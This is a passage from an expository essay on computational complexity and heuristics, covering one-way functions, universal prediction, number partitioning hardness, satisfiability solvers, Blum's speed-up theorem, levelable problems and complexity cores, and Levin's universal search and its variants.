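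If different inputs to f always give different outputs, then f(x) and r determine the hard-core bit, so "Is the count odd?" has a definite answer that fast methods cannot find. For other one-way functions, several inputs may give the same output, so the question needs a different form. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby showed in 1999 how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Such a generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast method can distinguish from a truly random one.

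Suppose someone tosses a coin. On heads, they run the generator on a random 500-bit seed and write down its 1,000-bit output. On tails, they write down 1,000 random bits. The problem is to decide whether the generator could have produced the string. The answer is always "yes" after heads, and after tails it is "yes" with probability at most 2^(−500). The problem is in NP because the seed certifies a "yes". But a fast heuristic that was right noticeably more than half the time would distinguish the generator's strings from random ones. As the seeds get longer, the margin by which any fast method can beat random guessing becomes negligible, and an estimator that always outputs one half is about as good as any other fast one.

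This failure is much worse than any the diagonal problem could guarantee. But the result assumes that one-way functions exist, and it applies to a distribution built to cause the failure.

### Predicting a process from its past

Whether a fast agent can learn to predict whatever its surroundings produce depends on the same assumption. Imagine a process that picks a secret x at random and prints f(x), then a random string r, then the hard-core bit. A fast observer can do essentially no better than guess the last bit, though an observer with unlimited computing power could predict it with certainty if f gives different outputs for different inputs.

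Impagliazzo and Levin argued in 1990 that the converse also holds. If one-way functions do not exist, a fast method can extrapolate every process that a fast program generates, which they called universal extrapolation. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives an exact definition. An extrapolator for a fast randomised program M is a fast program that sees one of M's outputs, but not the random bits, or seed, that produced it, and returns a seed of its own. For every such M and every polynomial p, there must be an extrapolator for which the distribution of the pair (returned seed, output) is within 1/p(n) of that of the true pair. In this version the extrapolator may use advice, and it only has to succeed at infinitely many lengths n.

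With such a program, the agent can predict a process by watching its first part, drawing a seed that fits what it has seen, rerunning the process with that seed and reading off what comes next. A seed that fits is an input that gives the observed output, so finding one means inverting a function that is easy to compute. If no one-way functions exist, a fast method can do this for any such function with high probability. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that a fast method can then also draw almost evenly from all the seeds that fit, which the agent needs to get the probabilities right.

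One gap remained, because an agent rarely has the program that generates its surroundings. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, note that Impagliazzo and Levin gave no details of their algorithm, and prove a version in which the predictor does not know the process. Their theorem has these conditions:

- A fast random procedure chooses a hidden starting state of s bits. At each stage, a fast randomised program prints a symbol and updates the state. The predictor sees only the symbols.
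- The predictor succeeds at a stage if its probabilities for the next symbol are within ε, in total variation distance, of those that someone who knew the process and its starting state would give. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event.)
- It must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ at a stage picked at random from the first O(s/(ε²δ)).

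A single fast predictor can do this for every such process if and only if no infinitely-often one-way function exists. Such a function is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, but not necessarily at all large ones.

The number of stages comes from a counting argument that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Whenever the predictor's probabilities are off by more than ε, it gains on average at least about ε² bits of information about the starting state from the next symbol. The state contains only s bits, so this can happen at roughly s/ε² stages at most. To keep those stages to a fraction δ of the total, the total must be about s/(δε²). With s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is a million stages, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. An earlier result by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum needed s/(ε⁴δ²) stages, or a billion with the same values, and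 required the predictor to have the program of the process.

Learners therefore do well in Pessiland, which Hirahara and Nanashima suggest renaming "Learnabilica". If one-way functions exist, the theorem implies that no fast predictor succeeds on every process. A fast predictor could still succeed on the weather, traffic and most other things an agent wants to predict.

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if computing K^t(x) is mildly hard on average over uniformly random strings x. Here K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. The result holds for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0. Mildly hard means that there is some polynomial p such that every fast randomised method gets K^t wrong on at least a share 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings, once n is large enough.

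One direction has a short proof. It uses the function that takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints in t steps. Anyone who can invert this function can find K^t(z) by searching for a program of length 1 that prints z, then one of length 2, and so on until the inverter finds one. Random programs print some strings more often than others, but every string of n bits has a program only a constant number of bits longer than the string, so no string is much rarer among the outputs than in a uniform draw. An inverter that seldom fails on the function's outputs therefore also seldom fails on random strings.

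The other direction is harder to prove for heuristics that may err than for errorless ones. A pseudorandom generator's outputs have short programs, made up of the generator's code and the seed, while random strings almost never do. A perfect method for K^t would tell them apart, and so would an errorless heuristic, since it could never give a high value to a generator's output. But a heuristic that may err could be wrong on exactly these outputs, which are a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass solved this by building a generator whose outputs are spread so widely that a heuristic with few errors must be right on many of them.

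A program that ignores x and always outputs n is within d log n of the right value for all but about a 1/n^d fraction of strings. Liu and Pass showed that a fast method that beats this trivial approximation even slightly could be used to break every one-way function.

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) drops the condition that a random procedure chooses the hidden state. Its predictor works for every program of s bits that runs in time t, including the few that the 2023 predictor could fail on, and it takes time polynomial in t. The result requires a stronger assumption, that time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity has a fast errorless heuristic on random strings. This assumption would hold in Heuristica, but it isn't known to hold in Pessiland.

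They also constructed a single family of fast predictors for sequences of bits and proved, without any assumptions, that if any fast predictor succeeds on a source, some member of the family does too. A predictor succeeds if its estimate is within a fixed ε of the next bit's true probability at all but a fraction ε of the positions. Some fast predictor succeeds on a source exactly when a fast program can compress the source's output piece by piece, in the order it arrives, to nearly the theoretical minimum.

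### Splitting a hundred numbers

Bounded halting and pseudorandom generators are artificial, and Bogdanov and Trevisan admit that the theory has few results about natural problems with natural distributions. The evidence about those problems is of a different kind. Mallarapu and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for the Number Partitioning Problem*, studied the task of splitting N numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. Researchers running a clinical trial face a version of this problem when they divide patients into treatment and control groups that should be similar in age or weight.

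If the N numbers are drawn independently from a standard bell curve, the best split is off by Θ(√N × 2^(−N)) with high probability. This is roughly because a random split is off by an amount of order √N, and there are 2^(N−1) splits to choose from. If their differences behave like independent draws, the smallest should be about √(2πN) × 2^(−N). For N = 100 this is 25 × 7.9 × 10^(−31), or about 2 × 10^(−29).

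The best known fast method, which Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published in 1983, does far worse. In its simplest form, it puts the two largest numbers in opposite groups and replaces them with their difference. It repeats this until one number is left, which is the difference between the sums of the two groups. From 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 it gets 6, 5, 4 and 1, then 4, 1 and 1, then 3 and 1, and finally 2, even though a perfect split exists, since 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4.

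On random numbers, Karmarkar and Karp's method reaches a difference of 2^(−Θ(log² N)). The Θ leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified, and this constant matters a good deal at N = 100, where log² N is about 44.1 with logarithms to base 2. If the constant is 1, the difference is 2^(−44.1), or 5 × 10^(−14). In 2008 Stefan Boettcher and Stephan Mertens used a non-rigorous calculation to estimate the constant at 1/2 for the simple version of the method, which gives 2 × 10^(−7). They also found that the formula is inaccurate for moderate N, so both figures are only illustrations. Even the smaller figure is more than 10^15 times the best possible difference.

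| Split of N = 100 random numbers | Constant used | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | √(2π) in front of √N × 2^(−N) | 2 × 10^(−29) |
| Karmarkar–Karp, favourable | 1 in the exponent | 5 × 10^(−14) |
| Karmarkar–Karp, Boettcher and Mertens's estimate | 1/2 in the exponent | 2 × 10^(−7) |

A large computer could still find the best split of 100 numbers. In 1974, Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni proposed listing the possible splits of each half of the numbers and matching them up, which reduces the work from 2^99 splits to roughly 2^50, or 10^15, steps. For 200 numbers, the same method takes about 10^30 steps.

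Mallarapu and Sellke gave evidence that no clever method will close the gap. They considered algorithms of coordinate degree D, whose outputs are sums of terms that each depend on at most D of the N numbers. A random rounding step then assigns each number to a group. They proved that such algorithms almost always fail to get the difference below about 2^(−D), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The proof uses the fact that when the numbers change very slightly, usually no good split of the new numbers is close to a good split of the old ones. A low-degree algorithm's output changes only slightly when its input does, so it usually cannot find good splits of both the old and the new numbers.

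Extending this to all fast methods requires assuming that algorithms of degree D do about as well as any method that runs in time exponential in D. Researchers take this assumption seriously because, as Wein (2021) explains in *Optimal low-degree hardness of maximum independent set*, low-degree polynomials match the best known fast methods on many statistical problems, such as finding a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a random network. Wein added to this list the problem of finding a large set of points with no links between them in a sparse random network. In 1976 Karp analysed a simple greedy method that finds sets about half the largest possible size, and no known fast method does better. Wein proved that low-degree algorithms can reach half but no more, at least if they must succeed with very high probability.

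Mallarapu and Sellke acknowledge weaknesses in this assumption. In its earlier applications, a small change to the input made little difference to the quality of a solution, but in number partitioning it makes a large difference. When they measured degree in the ordinary way, as the degree of a polynomial, they found that even polynomials of enormous degree can't match Karmarkar and Karp's method, which runs in polynomial time. Polynomial degree is therefore a poor proxy for running time on this problem, and coordinate degree might be too. In favour of coordinate degree, the trade-off it predicts matches what brute force achieves. Brute force can get a difference of about 2^(−E) by setting aside E of the numbers, splitting the rest roughly, and trying all 2^E ways of placing the ones set aside.

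Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan provided independent evidence in 2025. They showed that Karmarkar and Karp's method is nearly the best possible among fast ones if a well-studied lattice problem, finding the shortest vector, is hard in the worst case. That assumption could be false, but cryptographers have tried to refute it for decades without success. Together, the two results are good evidence that fast heuristics for number partitioning miss the best split almost every time.

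### Why satisfiability solvers do so well

In practice, however, engineers often solve large satisfiability problems quickly, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. Chip designers routinely translate the question "Can this circuit ever give a wrong result?" into a formula and run a satisfiability solver on it. Many of these formulas have millions of variables, and solvers often finish within minutes or hours.

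Most of these programs use clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. The solver guesses a value for one variable, follows the consequences and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and backs up. It never gives a wrong answer, so with a time limit it is an errorless heuristic.

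The same programs can fail on far smaller formulas, such as random 3-SAT formulas with fewer than a thousand variables and about 4.3 clauses per variable. For some formulas there is a proof that they must fail. In 1985 Armin Haken studied formulas which state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. He showed that refuting them by resolution, a basic rule for combining two clauses into a third, takes exponentially many steps. When a clause-learning solver finds a formula inconsistent, its run amounts to a resolution refutation, so without some additional technique it takes exponential time on these formulas, whether or not P equals NP.

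Formulas from industry seem to be easier because of how they arise. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed in 2003 that many of them have a small backdoor, a set of variables whose values, once fixed, leave a formula that simple deduction can solve. In a planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables, they found a backdoor of 12, which have only 4,096 combinations of values. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a solver also has to find the backdoor, and researchers still can't reliably predict from a formula's structure how long a solver will take.

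Engineers usually have a reason to think a circuit works, and when that reason is short, there is often a short proof of correctness for a solver to find. Cryptographers choose instances meant to have no such shortcut. The statement that a particular 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit numbers can be written as a formula with a few million variables, about as many as in the formulas chip designers solve every day. If the number is the product of two random primes, no existing solver comes close to finding the primes.

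## Is there at least a best fast heuristic?

Satisfiability solvers keep improving, and each generation solves formulas that the previous one could not. Such progress need not lead to a best fast heuristic, meaning one that still fails on some instances but that no other fast heuristic improves on. For many hard problems, no such heuristic exists. The oldest theorem of this kind is about programs that are always right, and a later one covers fast heuristics that sometimes say "don't know".

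### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. Write T_i(x) for the number of steps that program i takes on input x. His speed-up theorem can then be stated as follows:

For every computable function r, there is a solvable yes-or-no problem such that, for every program i that solves it, another program j also solves it and T_i(x) ≥ r(T_j(x)) for all but finitely many inputs x.

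If r(t) = 2^t, then on all but finitely many inputs, the second program takes at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the first takes. If the first takes 2^1000 steps on one of these inputs, the second takes at most 1,000. The theorem also applies to the second program, so a third is exponentially faster still on large enough inputs, and the sequence continues without end.

The proof that Hartmanis and Hopcroft gave in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971) measures memory first and then carries the result over to time. It uses a series of memory limits that grows extremely fast, with h(1) = 1 and h(n) = 2^(h(n−1)) + 1. The first four limits are 1, 3, 9 and 513 memory cells, and the fifth is a number with 155 digits. Inputs are whole numbers, and all programs appear in a numbered list. On input n, program i has an allowance of h(n − i) cells, so programs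 further down the list have less. In a yes-or-no version of the proof, these rules determine the correct answer for n:

1. Find the first program i below n that nobody has crossed off yet and that answers n with fewer cells than its allowance.
2. If there is one, the correct answer is the opposite of what it says. Cross it off.
3. If there is none, the correct answer is "no".

If program i solves this problem, it never gets crossed off, so it must use at least h(n − i) cells on all but finitely many inputs. We can build a second program that ignores the first i + 1 programs on the list. Beyond some input, every one of those programs that will ever be crossed off already has been, so they no longer affect the answers. The second program stores the answers up to that input in a table and afterwards simulates only the later programs, which takes at most h(n − i − 1) cells. Since h(n − i) is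 more than 2 to the power of h(n − i − 1), the second program uses exponentially less memory than program i.

The problem with the table is that no general procedure can work out how long it must be. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) describes an alternative in which the faster program stores only the number of programs it ignores that will ever be crossed off. If it ignores k programs, this number is between 0 and k, so the faster program is one of k + 1 known candidates. But nobody can tell which one, and the right candidate is slow on an unknown number of initial inputs.

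The speed-up theorem does not contradict the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems cannot be solved faster than a certain limit. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a blog post on Blum's result, explains that the hierarchy theorem only covers time-constructible limits and that the running times in the speed-up theorem are not time-constructible.

These problems are artificial. Van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that a problem built in this way could also encode an interesting mathematical theory, and he knew of no example. But the encyclopedia article *Blum's speedup theorem* reports that almost all computable yes-or-no problems can be sped up, in a topological sense of "almost all" that comes from the Baire category theorem.

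The theorem also implies little about fast heuristics. In the example above, every program that solves the problem needs more memory than any fixed tower of exponentials allows, so an agent with a polynomial budget could not finish running any of them.

### Errorless heuristics that can always be extended

The natural way to compare heuristics with a polynomial budget is by how many instances each one settles. One errorless heuristic *extends* another if it settles all the same instances and infinitely many more. Finite gains don't count because any heuristic can achieve them by storing the answers in a table. An errorless heuristic is *optimal* if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time errorless heuristic extends it.

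*Optimal approximations and polynomially levelable sets* (Orponen, Russo and Schöning, 1986) studies problems for which no heuristic is optimal in this sense. A problem is P-levelable if every polynomial-time errorless heuristic for it can be extended to recognise infinitely many more "yes" instances. Orponen, Russo and Schöning observed that a great many natural hard problems are levelable, according to *Levelable Sets and the Algebraic Structure of Parameterizations* (Witteveen and Torenvliet, 2017).

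The usual reason is padding. Chen, Flum and Müller's *Hard instances of algorithms and proof systems* defines a problem as paddable if one fast program can attach any string to an instance without changing the answer, and another can quickly read the string back. In satisfiability, for example, we can lengthen any formula by adding the clause "A or not A", which is always true.

That one clause is enough to show that satisfiability is levelable if P differs from NP. Let H be any fast errorless heuristic for satisfiability. H must say "don't know" about infinitely many satisfiable formulas. If it missed only finitely many, a table could list those, every other formula that H didn't accept would be unsatisfiable, and satisfiability would be in P. Now take each satisfiable formula F that H fails to settle and keep adding the clause, which produces longer and longer versions of F. There are two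 possibilities:

- For some F, H doesn't settle any of the longer versions. We can then give H an extra rule, which is to answer "yes" to F and to every formula made from F by adding this clause. The rule is correct because F is satisfiable, it is quick to check, and it settles infinitely many new formulas.
- For every F, H settles some longer version. Just before the first such version comes a formula G that H cannot settle, although it can settle G with one more copy of the clause. We can therefore build a heuristic that runs H and, if H fails, adds the clause once and runs H again. This settles every such G, and there are infinitely many of them, because F can be as long as we like and G is at least as long as F.

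Either way, H has an extension. The extension is itself a fast errorless heuristic, so the same argument applies to it.

The extension may need a larger budget. In the second case it runs H twice instead of once, and after m rounds of improvement the number of runs could reach m + 1. For satisfiability, this only multiplies the time by a constant, because the clause is short. In another problem, padding might square the length of the instance, so a heuristic that takes n³ steps on an instance of length n would take n⁶ on the padded version. The theorem allows this because both are polynomials. It doesn't rule out the possibility that an agent with a strict limit of n³ steps has a heuristic that no other heuristic within that limit can extend.

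If the agent gives up the polynomial limit, it can use Levin's universal search, which finds satisfying assignments within a constant factor of the time any other method needs. A stricter optimality requires an algorithm that always stops with the right answer and, on "yes" instances, is at most polynomially slower than any other algorithm. Chen and colleagues write that, as far as they know, it is still open whether any problem in NP but outside P has such an algorithm.

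Which problems are levelable depends partly on unproven assumptions. By the mid-1980s, researchers knew that none of the familiar NP-complete problems has an optimal errorless heuristic unless P equals NP, and that none of the familiar PSPACE-complete problems has one unless P equals PSPACE. An unfamiliar NP-complete problem might be an exception. An unproven 1977 conjecture by Leonard Berman and Juris Hartmanis implies that every NP-complete problem is paddable. *Autoreducibility, Mitoticity, and Immunity* notes that researchers cannot even show, without extra assumptions, that every NP-complete problem has an infinite set of "yes" instances that a fast method recognises.

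For harder classes, no assumption is needed. Every problem complete for exponential time is levelable. *Simplicity and Strong Reductions* (Schaefer and Fenner, 2004) proves the same for every problem complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP in which certificates may be exponentially long.

Some hard problems have an optimal errorless heuristic, though it may be worthless. Chen and colleagues mention that Berman and Hartmanis's work yields a problem, solvable in exponential time, that is hard almost everywhere, meaning that every fast errorless heuristic for it solves only finitely many instances. A program that always answers "don't know" is optimal for this problem, since any other fast errorless heuristic solves only finitely many more instances, which a finite table could also cover.

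### Instances that stay hard

Even if every heuristic for a problem can be extended, a long series of extensions will not necessarily settle nearly everything. *On Reducibility to Complex or Sparse Sets* (Lynch, 1975) proved that every decidable problem outside P has an infinite set of instances, called a complexity core, on which every correct program is slow. More exactly, for each correct program and each polynomial p, the program takes more than p(n) steps on all but finitely many members of the core, where n is the length of the instance.

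Lynch's proof builds the core by going through all instances in order, with a numbered list of programs and a list of ever larger polynomial time limits. At stage n it considers the first n programs and the nth limit:

1. If one of these programs answers the current instance quickly but wrongly, cross it off for good.
2. If all the remaining ones exceed the time limit, put the instance in the core and go on to stage n + 1.
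3. Otherwise, move to the next instance and stay at stage n.

A correct program is never crossed off, so from some stage on, an instance enters the core only if that program is too slow on it. The core is also infinite, because every stage ends. If some stage never ended, at least one of the n programs would answer quickly on every later instance, and after the stage's last crossing-off, every quick answer from the remaining programs would be right. Running those programs side by side, with a table for the earlier instances, would then solve the problem in polynomial time, which is impossible for a problem outside P.

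A problem can have both a core and an endless series of extensions. Suppose the instances form a grid with infinitely many rows, each infinitely long, and the best a fast errorless heuristic can do is settle some finite number of rows. A heuristic that settles 11 rows extends one that settles 10, because it adds a whole row, but it settles only one more instance in the first column. Each instance in that column can be settled by some heuristic, but no heuristic settles infinitely many of them, so the column is a core. In satisfiability, a row might consist of one formula and all its versions with extra copies of "A or not A".

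In this grid, the first two columns together are also a core, as are the first three, and so on, so no core is the largest. Witteveen and Torenvliet prove in general that, ignoring finite differences, a problem has a largest core exactly when it has an optimal errorless heuristic, and that this core consists of the instances the heuristic leaves unsettled. An agent therefore can't permanently divide the instances of a levelable problem into those worth trying with a quick method and those that are hopeless.

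A core also can't be used to determine whether a particular instance is hard. Witteveen and Torenvliet point out that adding finitely many instances to a core, or removing them, still leaves a core. This is inconvenient for cryptographers, who need a supply of hard instances. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) compares the hard instances of a problem to the good keys of a code based on that problem. It suggests that a few measurable parameters, such as the number of clauses per variable in a formula, will never describe hard instances satisfactorily.

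### What the extensions are worth

The extensions in the padding argument would have little practical use. One recognises a single formula with redundant clauses attached, and the other succeeds by adding a redundant clause. The new instances can also be extremely rare. If the clause has ten symbols, at most 100 of the formulas with up to 1,000 symbols are padded versions of a given F, while the total number of formulas grows exponentially with length.

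Larger gains are possible for problems that are complete for exponential time, and there the result also covers heuristics that can give wrong answers. For any fixed power k and any fast heuristic, there is another fast heuristic that makes at least n^k fewer errors on instances of length up to n, once n is large enough. With k = 5 and n = 100, that would be 10 billion fewer errors. But there are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of 0s and 1s up to that length, so the failure rate would fall by less than one part in 10^20.

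Natural problems can have this kind of improvement too. Van Emde Boas describes an example by Hartmanis in which each instance consists of the text of a program, a separator and any string. The correct answer is "no" if the program, given the whole instance, says "yes" within a certain memory limit. Otherwise the answer is "yes". By the diagonal argument, any program that solves this problem must exceed the limit on every instance that begins with its own text, and the answer to all of those is "yes". A better program first checks whether the instance begins with the old program's text and, if so, says "yes" at once. But the better program has a different text, and it must exceed the limit on the instances that begin with that text.

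By reductions, this weakness extends to decidable mathematical theories, including WS1S, the language of Stockmeyer and Meyer's theorem. Every procedure that decides such a theory takes prohibitively long on some infinite families of sentences that a very simple check could settle. Van Emde Boas calls these families "sequences of trivialities".

For problems at least as hard as everything in exponential time, Chen and colleagues describe a fast procedure that takes any program for such a problem and produces a series of "yes" instances on which the program's running time outgrows every polynomial, although another program could handle them quickly. An opponent who knows an agent's method could use this procedure to choose questions that waste the agent's time. An agent whose questions come from engineering or the weather has no particular reason to expect such instances.

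Whether an optimal heuristic exists is therefore a poor guide to how good the available ones are. A satisfiability solver might settle every formula a chip designer gives it and still have endless extensions, while the program that always outputs "don't know" is optimal for Berman and Hartmanis's problem. Most of these extensions don't matter to an agent that cares about its average error and ignores very small differences.

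## How close can one fixed procedure come to the best method for each problem?

An agent with several heuristics for the same problem can run them in rotation instead of choosing one, provided it can quickly check their answers. As in the earlier factoring example, each heuristic runs for one step per round. Suppose three heuristics need 2, 900 and 40 steps on one instance, and 700, 3 and 50 on another. Rotation finishes the first instance within two rounds, or 6 steps, and the second within three rounds, or 9 steps.

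Rotation takes at most 15 steps for the two instances together, not counting the checks. The first heuristic alone would need 702 steps, the second 903 and the third 90. Rotation can therefore beat using any one heuristic alone, because different heuristics are quick on different instances. But rotation depends on the agent being able to check answers. If the third heuristic sometimes stopped after one step with a wrong answer, an agent that couldn't check it would accept it.

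The turns don't have to be equal. An agent that expects the first heuristic to be fastest most often could give it half of the steps and each of the other two a quarter. The first would then take about twice its own running time, and the others about four times theirs. In general, a method with a share w of the steps finishes within about 1/w times its own running time. Because the shares can add up to at most one, favouring one method slows the others.

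### Running every program at once

Even an infinite list of methods can have shares that add up to one. Suppose each program is a string of 0s and 1s, no program is the beginning of another, and a program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l). This share is the probability that a series of fair coin tosses begins with that program. No series can begin with two different programs, so the shares add up to at most one.

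Universal search, introduced in Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), applies to problems where the task is to find something that a fast method can check, such as a satisfying assignment or a factor of a number. Levin stated without proof that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor, plus an amount that grows at most polynomially with the length of the instance. If some program of l bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, universal search finds one within about 2^l × t steps.

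No machine can literally run infinitely many programs side by side. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi that works in phases:

1. In phase i, take every program shorter than i bits and run it on the instance from the beginning. A program of l bits gets 2^(i−l) steps.
2. Check everything these programs output, and stop if something is a solution.
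3. Otherwise, go on to phase i + 1.

A program that needs t steps, including the check, succeeds in the first phase i for which 2^(i−l) is at least t, so 2^i is less than 2 × 2^l × t. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps because the shares add up to at most one. All the phases through phase i together take less than 2 × 2^i steps, which is less than 4 × 2^l × t.

The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the instance. If P equals NP, some program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, and so universal search does too, although nobody knows what that program is. This is consistent with there being no best polynomial-time errorless heuristic for satisfiability, because universal search has no time limit and runs forever on a formula with no satisfying assignment.

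The factor 2^l is enormous for any program of realistic size. If the right program is 20 bits long, the factor is about a million, so a job that program does in one second takes the fixed procedure about 12 days, or up to seven weeks with the phases. At 40 bits, the same job takes about 35,000 years. Ordinary text uses 8 bits per character, so 40 bits is five characters. A short program of 1,000 characters has a factor of about 10^2408.

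Levin recalled in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on his 2021 talk, that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought this kind of optimality too abstract. Kolmogorov was more interested in Levin's other discovery, a version of what we now call NP-completeness, but he agreed that Levin could include the optimal search in the same paper.

### Using proofs instead of checks

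Universal search is of little use when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one takes about n^2.81, but he knew of no quicker way to check a product. (A randomised check that Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed in 1977 takes about n² steps, with a small chance of missing an error.) Hutter therefore designed an algorithm that looks for proofs that a program is correct, instead of checking its answers. It runs three processes side by side:

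- The first gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, looking for any which show that some program p always gives the right answer and takes at most t_p(x) steps on each instance x.
- The second also gets 10%. It computes these time bounds for the current instance and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest known bound for 1 step, then starts again and runs the current favourite for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, until a run finishes.

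For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the third process. Once p is the favourite, the process finishes in a run whose limit is at most twice t_p(x). All its runs together then take at most 4 × t_p(x) steps, and dividing by 80% gives 5 × t_p(x).

Hutter avoids multiplying the whole running time by 2^l by giving most of the computer's time to one program at a time. The exponential factor appears in the constants instead. His bound for c_p is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a factor of order L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, 40 × 2^(L+1) alone is about 10^303. The algorithm spends this time once per instance, however large the instance is, so for large enough tables it would be at most about five times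 slower than the best provable method. If an n² log n method for multiplying tables exists and has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm already achieves that growth rate, even though nobody has found the method.

The proof requirement also makes Hutter's result consistent with Blum's speed-up theorem, under which some problems have no fastest program. Hutter compares his algorithm only with programs whose correctness and time bounds have proofs, and the ever faster programs in Blum's theorem don't all have them. This restriction is serious for heuristics, because a satisfiability solver has a proof of correctness, but nobody can prove in advance that it will finish a chip designer's formula in ten minutes. Hutter acknowledges that his algorithm is optimal only up to a huge constant factor unless there is a good time bound that is quick to compute, and that it doesn't help with poorly specified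 problems.

### Are the constants too large to matter?

A guarantee with a slowdown factor of 2^l still holds for an agent with a deadline, but it may cover very little. If the factor is a million and the agent has one hour, the guarantee covers only what the competitor could do in 3.6 milliseconds. Hutter gives a similar warning about notation that hides constants, because it treats 10^42 like any other constant.

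Unless P = NP, no better scheme for sharing time can reduce the exponential factor to a polynomial in the length of the competing program, as Trevisan (2010) notes in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*. For any satisfiable formula with n variables, one of the competing programs contains a satisfying assignment and prints it. This program is only slightly longer than n bits and finishes almost at once, so a universal search with a polynomial slowdown would find the assignment in polynomial time, which would put satisfiability in P.

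Levin replied that the constants may not be as large as people assume. He argued that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, not for writing mathematics, yet people proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so brains must have quite efficient and universal ways of guessing. In his version of the search, the difficulty of finding a solution is the length of a program that produces it plus the logarithm of the program's running time, and each extra bit the programming language requires doubles the search time. He suggested that brains may use a language that requires very few extra bits, though he called this "just a feeling".

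Levin also posed the open question of whether a complete search problem has an algorithm that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of ten on any infinite set of instances. One complete search problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Levin's theorem gives an algorithm that others can beat only by constant factors, but it leaves open whether those factors have to be large.

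The success of mathematicians is weak evidence about universal search, because they start with years of training. A technique that would take pages to explain from first principles takes a few words once everyone knows it. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, develop this idea, which they trace to Ray Solomonoff. If an agent can reuse parts of earlier solutions, it can describe a good program for a new task in fewer bits, and each bit saved halves the search. They prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the amount of information shared by the past data and the new solution. With 30 bits in common, the search could be up to a billion times faster. The result assumes that the agent can check its answers, and unrelated experience gives no speed-up.

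Engineers have applied the same idea by giving useful instructions short codes. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search* (2010), acknowledged that universal search had been little used because of the slowdown. They built domain knowledge into the language, so programs made of a few powerful instructions became very short and the search found them early.

A more recent method, Levin tree search, gets its shares from a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, and *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses it to decide which partial chains of reasoning a language model should continue. The search divides the number of steps in each partial solution by the probability that the policy gives to that series of steps, and always continues the partial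 solution with the lowest result.

The search examines at most about C partial solutions before reaching a solution of cost C. Every series of steps it examines before then has a cost of at most C, so its length is at most C times its probability. The examined series that the search has not yet extended have probabilities that add up to at most one, so their lengths add up to at most C. Every partial solution examined lies along one of these series.

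The guarantee therefore depends on how good the policy is. If a solution has 10 steps and the policy gives each correct step a probability of 0.5, the bound on search effort is 10 × 2^10, or about 10,000. If the probability is 0.9, the bound is about 29. If the policy gives any necessary step a probability of zero, the search never reaches the solution.

The objection therefore rules out searching blindly through all programs, but not sharing time among a few good methods. An agent with ten methods can give each an equal share of its time and take ten times as long as the best one would alone. Or it can give its favourite half the time and split the rest equally, which takes twice as long if the favourite is best and 18 times as long if another method is. Whether these slowdowns are acceptable depends on how much the methods' running times differ. On hard satisfiability problems, one solver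 may take a thousand times as long as another, so a tenfold slowdown is worth accepting to avoid relying on the slower one.

### When to give up and start again

An agent with only one heuristic can still gain from sharing time among several runs if the heuristic makes random choices. Suppose each run finishes in 10 steps with probability 0.1 and otherwise never finishes. If the agent starts one run and waits, it will probably wait forever. If it stops each run after 10 steps and restarts with new random choices, it needs 10 runs on average, or 100 steps. Satisfiability solvers that make random choices often show a milder form of this behavior, finishing quickly on some runs and taking extremely long on others.

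The difficulty is that an agent seldom knows the right moment to stop. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a schedule that works reasonably well for every heuristic whose runs are independent and whose answers are always right when it finishes. The lengths of the runs are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

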